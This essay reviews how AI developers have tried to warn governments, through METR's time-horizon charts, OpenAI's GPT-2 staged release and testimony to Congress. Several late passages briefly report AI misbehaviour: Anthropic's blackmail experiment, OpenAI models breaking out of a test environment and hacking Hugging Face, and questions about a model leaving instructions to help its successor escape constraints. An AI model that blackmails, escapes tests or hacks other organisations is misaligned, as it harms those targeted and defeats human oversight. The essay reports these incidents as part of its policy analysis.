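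On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. That is close to the doubling time in the 2018 chart, but only by coincidence, since the 2018 chart measured the computing power used to build models rather than what the models could do. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

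An official can understand a day of skilled work without knowing what a petaflop is, but the figure can be misread. It describes how long a person would take to do a task, not how long the AI works, and it applies only to the kinds of task METR tested. The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the results on those were worse. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

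Others have challenged the measurement itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like a tenfold gain on the chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a forum user, ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more to someone who wants to know how fast to prepare, so these results are fairly reassuring about the chart.

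The most damaging criticism for a policymaker is that the charts may overstate how well AI performs on work outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is weaker evidence against METR's own measurements, because Naam tested estimates that other people had derived from a different index. But officials are quite likely to see the chart in extrapolated form.

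METR's chart has reached the people who write for governments. It is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to foxphilip in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. In *Against the METR graph*, Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people’s first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". However, neither source names a government that changed its policy because of the chart.

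### Does a chart warn without accelerating?

A chart gives competitors much less than a model does, because they can use a model, copy it or study how it behaves. Amodei and Hernandez worked mostly from published papers, so a rival lab could have done the same calculations in a few weeks.

But investors can use the same chart to decide where to put money that officials can use to see the need to prepare. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that if you run a chip company such as Nvidia, "you show this graph to your investors" as proof of demand. He was describing an obvious use, not an actual case, so his remark is evidence of an incentive but doesn't show that anyone spent money because of the graph. Parts of the 2018 post would still have suited a sales presentation. OpenAI noted that the largest runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, that the world spent $1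 trillion a year on hardware, and that "absolute limits remain far away".

Koehler and colleagues list six authors for *AI and compute*, and three of them, Amodei, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later backed the plan to train GPT-3, which continued the trend the chart showed. They may well have done so without the chart, since they already believed in scale. The chart's critics gave investors reasons for caution, and anyone who trusted Lohn and Musser's price estimates would have hesitated to invest in ever-larger training runs.

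METR's chart is probably more exciting to investors than OpenAI's was, because it concerns work that customers pay for. Transformer describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Software companies can see a business opportunity in the same prospect that should concern a labour ministry.

METR also can't plot a new point until a company has built a new model. Its staff can warn governments without training models themselves only because companies keep building more capable ones.

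## What did the staged release of GPT-2 test, and what did it show?

In February 2019, nine months after the computing-power chart, OpenAI tried a different kind of warning. It published samples of text from GPT-2, a new language model, and announced that it would hold back the full model for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment. Its staff described in advance what they hoped would happen and later reported what they found, so we can check how well it worked.

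### The release, step by step

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in a matching style. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the continuation introduced a fictional Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who had found their valley by chance. It usually took a few tries to get a good sample, though about half the attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. The model also sometimes described fires burning under water.

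The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

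In the announcement, OpenAI also asked governments to start or expand programmes to monitor the spread and social impact of AI, and to "measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems". In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misuse.

OpenAI set no timetable for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called its approach a staged release in May, when it published the second model.

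| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector, an updated report |

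### The leaky lawn mower

On the day of the announcement, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell of OpenAI's policy team recorded a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that knows its mower sometimes drips oil. Most manufacturers wouldn't open their press campaign by announcing the leak, but OpenAI had more or less done that. Journalists felt that the harms of AI got too little coverage, so OpenAI would give them a story about harms and someone to interview. Clark's hypothesis was that "maybe we can get a better discussion to come out the other side."

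The hypothesis concerns journalists and the quality of public debate. Brundage's related aim was to start a debate and establish a norm for other labs. He said that AI labs had withheld results before, but that OpenAI had done so explicitly because of possible misuse and had explained its decision publicly. Neither man's statement included a prediction that a government would act. Clark did care about reaching policymakers, and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to them and others. But the experiment, as he described it, could have succeeded without any official doing anything differently.

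OpenAI staff gave further reasons in interviews for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation about how AI researchers share their work. A senior member of the company, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought AI researchers had to start changing their publishing habits while the change still seemed like a joke, or they wouldn't be ready in five years, when it would matter. Competition was another reason. In January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting use for one of their models, and Cameron thought OpenAI should "try and frame this" before others did.

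Shevlane points out that OpenAI was running two experiments at once. It wanted to learn how dangerous the model was, by watching what people did with the smaller versions, and whether staged release could work. Nearly all the numbers it collected concern the model's danger.

### What OpenAI measured

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues set out the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Fifteen people wrote the final version, most from OpenAI and the rest from its research partners and Harvard.

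The best evidence concerns whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. According to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), they wanted to imitate a propagandist with time to choose among outputs, so they threw out stories with bad grammar, obvious factual errors or sudden changes of subject. One weaker output drifted from Kim Jong Un to a recipe for Easter cake. They showed the remaining stories to people recruited online, about 500 for each of the three larger models.

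Readers found the surviving stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In August, OpenAI had reported 72% for one group of readers, compared with 83% for real articles from the Times.

For a second study, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and the researchers cleaned them automatically. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The top score works out at about 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small gap as a reason for releasing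 the largest.

In the comments, one reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but many others explained errors away because the story seemed plausible overall. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author wasn't human.

These results are useful but narrow. Every story was based on the same article, on a subject that few Americans know well. In the second study, Kreps and McCain describe no group that read a real article, so the scores compare the models with one another but not with a journalist. They also surveyed each model's readers in turn, so differences between the groups might explain some of the gap between the models.

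OpenAI said in August that a working system for detecting GPT-2's writing would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, and its detectors fell short of that. In May it had published a simple detector for distinguishing GPT-2's writing from a person's, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. By November a better detector could recognise the largest model's writing about 95% of the time. If its mistakes fell evenly on human and machine writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

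To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Its staff saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and said the discussion had declined by mid-May. So OpenAI's warning had briefly interested some of the people it was worried about. They showed little technical skill, so this probably did no harm, but a warning about a more usable system could do harm. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little chance of detecting misuse by a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

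Four universities and institutes, including Cornell, got early access to the larger models. The University of Oregon studied bias, the University of Texas at Austin studied detection, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied extremism. Middlebury's researchers further trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing. The copies produced propaganda that was mostly consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector did much worse on it. This outside research provided the most direct evidence that someone could misuse GPT-2.

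The terms of access limited those outsiders' independence by giving OpenAI a say over what they could publish about a danger it had itself announced. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to submit a paper for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

### How quickly did others catch up?

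By August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. None had yet published a full-size model, but one came out later that month.

Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and put it online. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided it. They argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if it was difficult to copy, which they had just disproved. They also argued that large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

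Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had already announced his own full-size copy in June, saying he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work, and said he did the main training run on computers that Google lent him for free. He changed his mind about the release after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. He still stood by most of his objections, but decided that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original, so little was lost by withholding it.

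Other groups built comparable models for their own purposes. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, which could write and detect fake news, but at first they withheld its largest versions. By September, the software company Salesforce had released CTRL, a large model whose style users could control more easily, along with an analysis of its effects on society.

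Withholding the model therefore delayed the public release of one the same size by about six months. That is long enough to study a model or brief a legislature, though many laws take longer to pass. OpenAI also had trouble finding out how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they mostly couldn't learn how these efforts were going, while Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times, without success, to contact GPT-2's creators with technical questions.

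### How did people react?

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the release strategy. According to a retrospective on the CSET website, they saw it as a deliberate effort to create hype, and thought that withholding the model damaged the openness that lets scientists check each other's work. People in AI policy and governance mostly approved. They were glad that someone had begun to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky.

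The two groups were partly judging different things. Researchers asked whether GPT-2 justified the fuss, while policy specialists asked whether the field would need the practice. Someone could therefore think that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's danger and still done something useful.

The criticism most damaging to Clark's hypothesis came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing access to academics, and had backed its claims with bullet points instead of a serious risk assessment. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for keeping a software flaw quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it, because no manufacturer can fix the public's tendency to believe fake news.

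The debate certainly grew, but it's less clear that it improved. OpenAI did get a discussion of publishing norms, and in June it began working on them with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. CSET's retrospective calls the discussion a step in the right direction, but adds that researchers did not agree on any firm norms in 2019.

Officials also heard about GPT-2. OpenAI discussed misuse of language models with policymakers in defence and intelligence, Clark gave a talk at the US government's Global Engagement Center, and in June the company testified to Congress about synthetic media, including text. Solaiman and colleagues write that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, which suggests that some officials saw these models as tools as well as threats.

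These contacts show that officials paid attention, but not that they changed any policy. Looking back five years later, Clark named no law, budget or agency that came out of the episode. Any such measure would be hard to attribute to GPT-2, because politicians were already worried about faked media. In the interview on release day, Clark mentioned a bill against deepfakes that Senator Ben Sasse had introduced.

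### Second thoughts

Clark published that reassessment in 2024, in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with far better systems that appeared much later, and that the effects had so far been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been one that OpenAI didn't list, the mass production of low-grade web pages to make money.

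Clark thought the predicted timing was wrong because OpenAI's staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, and very few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. In his view, people who understand a technology well can often say what will happen, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale or how severely.

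Clark also conceded that OpenAI had made strong claims without enough experiments to support them. For instance, it had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others, but had never tested whether they could. He thought the study of fake news articles had helped because it gave the discussion some facts. His criticism is close to EFF's from 2019, and it applies to anyone who wants to use a model as a warning, because an official can't tell from an impressive sample whether the model makes fraud or propaganda cheaper.

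Clark suspected that the warning had backfired and that a normal open release would have led to fewer copies, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He named CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and Grover as examples of this reaction. OpenGPT-2 fits well, since its creators set out to show how easy copying was, but the other two fit less well. Grover's creators held back their largest models much as OpenAI had, and Salesforce drew on the Partnership on AI's work on publication norms when it decided to release CTRL. The number of copies is also a doubtful measure of harm. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in February, fewer people would have built copies because everyone would already have had access to the original.

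Clark's final argument was that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls as fast as GPT-2's did. Starting from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, he calculated that the same job would cost around $250 in 2024. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, put the cost at about $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. This is a strong argument against trying to suppress a model permanently, but OpenAI had only said it was buying time, which is enough for a warning.

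The experience made Clark more cautious about regulation. He distrusted proposals for licensing AI developers, restricting open models or pausing development worldwide, because governments rarely give back powers. He preferred a few policies that would make sense in any future, but the only one he still backed with confidence was the 2019 request that governments monitor AI and measure its capabilities. He conceded that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as the labs expected.

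He also recalled that when OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2, they saw "all the successors to it" that they could build by making it bigger. He now called GPT-2 one of the first warning shots. But the announcement had mostly warned about fake text. OpenAI did mention that more data and computation should improve performance, but in a technical passage that few journalists or officials would have seen as the main news. People who correctly concluded that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous could easily have missed the trend toward more capable models.

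OpenAI's view of the episode has changed more than once. In November 2019 it considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. By 2022 it had sold access to later models, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". OpenAI's remark about "outsized caution" comes from *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which also argues that anyone who expects AGI to arrive in one leap can prepare only by practising on weak systems.

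Brundage defended the staged release as an early case of the gradual approach. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, he also denied that any of the caution had rested on expecting a sudden leap, and said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for being careful. He worried that OpenAI was now setting a standard under which people with concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted.

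The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. On release day, he told 80,000 Hours that evidence for gradual progress in AI was building up. OpenAI is right that staff saw GPT-2 partly as practice, as Cameron's remarks show, but people can practise for gradual change too. Brundage's version oversimplifies slightly, because OpenAI had announced no steps in February.

### What was the comparison?

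OpenAI had very little to compare the results of its staged release with. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but this could mean that its caution worked, that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals, or that the criminals were well hidden. Clark's retrospective favours the second explanation, since serious misuse came only with better models, even after anyone could download the full GPT-2.

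Researchers could have compared GPT-2 with CTRL, a large language model that Salesforce released without a nine-month staged rollout. They could have measured how often people misused each model, how journalists covered it and how many groups built copies. The comparison would have been rough, because the models differed and GPT-2 was far more famous, but it might have shown whether withholding a model made any difference.

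No one measured the effect on governments. That would have required asking a group of officials what they expected from AI and what they planned to do about it, both before and after they saw GPT-2, and ideally comparing them with a similar group who had only read a forecast. Solaiman and colleagues report how 600 members of the public rated stories about a North Korean ship, but include no survey of policymakers.

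The stages became less informative as the year went on. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had continued with its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Publishing the last model could show that a lab was able to finish such a process, but the delay was no longer keeping the capability from anyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some specialists still recommend staged release. It also describes how the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began a similar process in 2022.

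## What have lab leaders' testimony and briefings achieved?

OpenAI first testified to Congress in November 2016, before GPT-2 existed, when co-founder Greg Brockman spoke at a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." Leaders of OpenAI and later Anthropic have since given committees dated forecasts of what AI would do and specific requests for government action. We can therefore check whether the forecasts came true and whether the government acted on the requests.

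### Five ways to reach lawmakers

| Channel | What a developer can show | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Written and oral testimony | Forecasts, and test results in outline | Anyone who reads the record; members and other witnesses can object on the spot |
| Written follow-up questions | Detailed answers, prepared with staff | Anyone, once the committee prints them |
| Private dinners and demonstrations | A working model | The guests, while the event lasts |
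| Closed briefings | Results too sensitive to publish | Officials and staff in the room |
| Notice to an agency before release | The model itself | Government testers, if they have the skills and the access |

Testimony shows policymakers less than a private dinner or closed briefing can, but it is easier to check. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of Altman's first appearance, shows him testifying under oath beside Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for challenging claims about AI. Four senators then sent Altman written questions. At a private dinner, a company can impress guests more by letting them watch a model at work, but it usually chooses what they see. In a closed briefing, it can describe a danger in detail, but nobody outside the room can tell whether it exaggerated.

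### Asking for measurement, 2018–2019

In April 2018 Clark told a House Oversight subcommittee that AI could now produce nearly photorealistic fakes, and that the implications for automated propaganda were "chilling and real". He relied on published research, including a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had helped to write. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) suggested having NIST lead the government's measurement of AI, and perhaps reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995. Clark said the government would get a more accurate view of AI by learning about it for itself than by relying on witnesses, however well-meaning.

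Two months later Brockman told two House Science subcommittees that AGI might arrive sooner than most people expected. His main evidence, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was OpenAI's computing chart. He correctly forecast at least five more years of growth in computing power, but said nobody knew whether that would be enough for AGI. He also asked for measurement and for governments to lay the foundations for international cooperation, warning that a more adversarial climate for building AGI would probably lead to a worse outcome.

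In June 2019, four months after the GPT-2 announcement, Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee about synthetic media and to the House Science Committee about AI's "Societal and Ethical Implications". That December, Congress ordered the intelligence agencies to report on foreign use of deepfakes and set up a prize for detecting them. Politicians were already worried about deepfakes, so Clark deserves only some of the credit.

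Clark's request for NIST has also been fairly successful. At the start of 2021, Congress passed a law directing NIST to develop AI standards and a framework for managing AI's risks. Money was harder to get. In 2024 Clark was back in Washington asking for ample funding for NIST and the new US AI Safety Institute, Axios reported. A year later Senator Maria Cantwell complained that seven bills the Senate Commerce Committee had approved in 2024, including one on NIST standards, had stalled at the end of the session.

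### Altman's dinner and Amodei's forecast

Altman reached far more members in 2023. The evening before his May hearing, he demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 House members at the Capitol. According to *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, a New York Times report, he asked it to write a bill naming a post office after one of his hosts, Representative Ted Lieu. By June he had met at least 100 members of Congress.

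One guest told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the audience was "riveted" and that the demonstration caused much amusement. An official who thought AI was all hype might have learned something from it. But a bill about a post office doesn't illustrate any danger, and there is little reason to think that members who enjoyed the evening were alarmed by it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal gave the more worrying demonstration. He opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, made from his speeches. He then asked what would have happened if the remarks had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". His comment is good evidence that a public release can put AI on the agenda. Blumenthal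 also needed no special access, since anyone could use the tools.

Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the most capable models (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

The Senate's next big step was a closed meeting in September with the heads of the largest technology companies. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported that the executives loosely endorsed regulation but agreed on little about what it should contain. According to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), senators couldn't question the executives directly, and Hawley wanted them to testify publicly instead.

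Amodei gave the same Judiciary subcommittee a more specific warning in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts tested whether AI could supply the difficult, unpublished steps in making a biological weapon. They found that existing systems could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of them unless developers added safeguards.

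Senators had to take most of this on trust. Amodei gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", offered private briefings to any senator who wanted more, and said the officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the steps an AI can help with, but withholding the details meant the public could not judge the most alarming claim in the testimony and outside scientists could not repeat the study.

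He asked for tighter security around chips and trained models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and funding for research into testing methods. He conceded that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, but said this might be necessary.

Amodei also explained why someone so worried about AI would build it. He cited its benefits, the danger of leaving it to adversaries, and the need for powerful models in safety research. On the third point, he added that being at the frontier let Anthropic "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today". So in 2023 a government heard the argument for building AI to alert governments, but only as a supplement to one of three other reasons.

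### Was the biology forecast right?

The two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, just before it began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

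On this evidence, Amodei was roughly right about the timing. But both judgements came from companies assessing their own products, and failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. His forecast was also hard to disprove, because he predicted only a "substantial risk", and only if there were no safeguards. Counting attacks wouldn't show whether he was right either, because he was forecasting a capability rather than an attack.

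The clearer case was in cybersecurity, which Amodei had listed among his concerns but barely discussed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, two years and nine months after the hearing.

Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* recounts that a senator at the 2023 hearing asked, "Will the Senate actually act?" Hawley and Blumenthal, who led both that hearing and Altman's, later introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. The programme is close to what Amodei had asked for, and the bill may be the best evidence that testimony left a lasting impression on particular lawmakers. The bill was still not law in 2026, when Hawley told Raw Story that "there needs to be legislation on this" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

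### Why did Altman's requests change?

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a quite different request. He and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave urged lawmakers on the Commerce Committee to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he did not want ill-considered rules to slow American companies down. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation* reports that when asked whether NIST should set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful.

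One explanation is that he had become less worried. He told the committee that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" in 2023, when people were unsure what it would mean. He said that more than 500 million people now used it every week, and that scientists told OpenAI it made them two or three times as productive. Someone who had expected wide use to cause serious harm might reasonably have become less worried after seeing this.

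The other explanation is that Washington had changed. The Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), begins with Ted Cruz, the chairman, calling a proposed testing regime "something out of Orwell" and saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman spoke soon afterwards and said he was very inspired by Cruz's remarks. In February he had credited President Trump with a "vibe shift" in Silicon Valley, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman credits Trump for ‘vibe shift’ in Silicon Valley* (2025).

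Forecasts of powerful AI can frighten officials into preparing for it, but Altman had also used one to appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. Shortly before the inauguration, he told Trump by phone that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, people familiar with the call told the New York Times (republished in The Japan Times, 2025). Altman was then preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI plans.

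By September 2026 his company, OpenAI, had changed its position again and was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). New dangers could explain the change, since OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Business interests could also explain it. After the government suddenly restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, executives who had backed deregulation wanted formal rules because the improvised ones were worse, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

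Politics seems the better explanation for Altman's 2025 testimony. He was asking the new administration for help with power and data centres, and his message suited that audience. His views may have changed as well, but lawmakers couldn't have told from the testimony whether they had.

It is also hard to credit Altman with what Congress did next. Within a week of his testimony, a House committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Congress later dropped the moratorium. That September, Cruz introduced a bill to let companies test AI products under lighter rules, but he had announced it at the hearing before Altman testified.

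### From open hearings to closed doors

In June 2025 Clark, now at Anthropic, told the House committee on competition with China that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter export controls and a stronger federal ability to test models. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a detailed account of the hearing by the blogger thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had held.

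Anthropic's blackmail experiment reached one policymaker here, Representative Neal Dunn, and a member of Anthropic's staff later said the experiment was meant for policymakers. Dunn asked Clark whether an AI might use his bank information against him. Clark said that publishing such research and testing models would help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI systems to follow human values and the law.

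thezvi thought Clark had been too reassuring. When a member asked whether safety slowed companies down, Clark compared it to airbags and seat belts, which had helped to sell cars. He also talked a good deal about beating China. An executive who wants to be invited back has reason to say what a committee likes to hear, and this one had called its hearing "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Seven years after Brockman warned against an adversarial climate, a lab leader was telling Congress that winning the race was necessary, though not sufficient.

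Clark's date for powerful AI has only just come into range, and the definition is loose enough that people will argue over whether he was right. Another of his forecasts is easier to check. In September 2025, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, he planned to tell lawmakers that Anthropic's $5 billion in annual revenue was "small potatoes compared to where it'll be in a year". By the following August the company was on course for $65 billion. A lawmaker who believed him would have been right about how fast the business would grow, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how dangerous AI is.

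In 2026 much of the contact became private. Amodei met Republicans from the Senate Banking Committee in February (Rabello, *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday*, 2026). In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their latest models (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, 2026). Altman was due to meet the leaders of both parties in the House in June (UPI, *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C.*, 2026).

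On 10 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to bring the chief executives in to testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 written questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. But Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson could make the hearing happen. In September, Johnson, who had co-hosted Altman's dinner in 2023, was talking about a "partnership" with AI companies.

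Lawmakers have at least written more bills. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put frontier AI under federal oversight. But when the heads of the leading labs all called for regulation that September, they met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described as "political intransigence". Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) found that the companies disagreed too. OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the result would let the industry police itself.

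### Should lawmakers trust the warnings?

The people giving these warnings run companies that the proposed rules would govern. Critics disagree about what is wrong with that.

Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought Altman's friendly reception in 2023 showed how well private dinners work. She said executives encourage the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp, which moves accountability from elected officials "into the hands of the industry that is benefiting". On this view, the risk is that AI will be regulated weakly or not at all.

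David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, worries about strict AI rules. He accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of regulatory capture, by which he means using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks says a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He says it would hold companies back while China carried on (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

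Amodei replied that it depends on what is in the regulation. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. That is a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a company just above the threshold, which would face the same rules as Anthropic with far less money to pay for compliance. Anthropic might also lose less than its rivals from a slowdown that began while it was ahead.

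Events so far fit West's complaint better than Sacks's charge. Sacks's charge depends on a strict federal law, which Congress had not passed by September 2026. Companies have had plenty of private access, and OpenAI reportedly worked with the White House on a June 2026 order about testing its own products.

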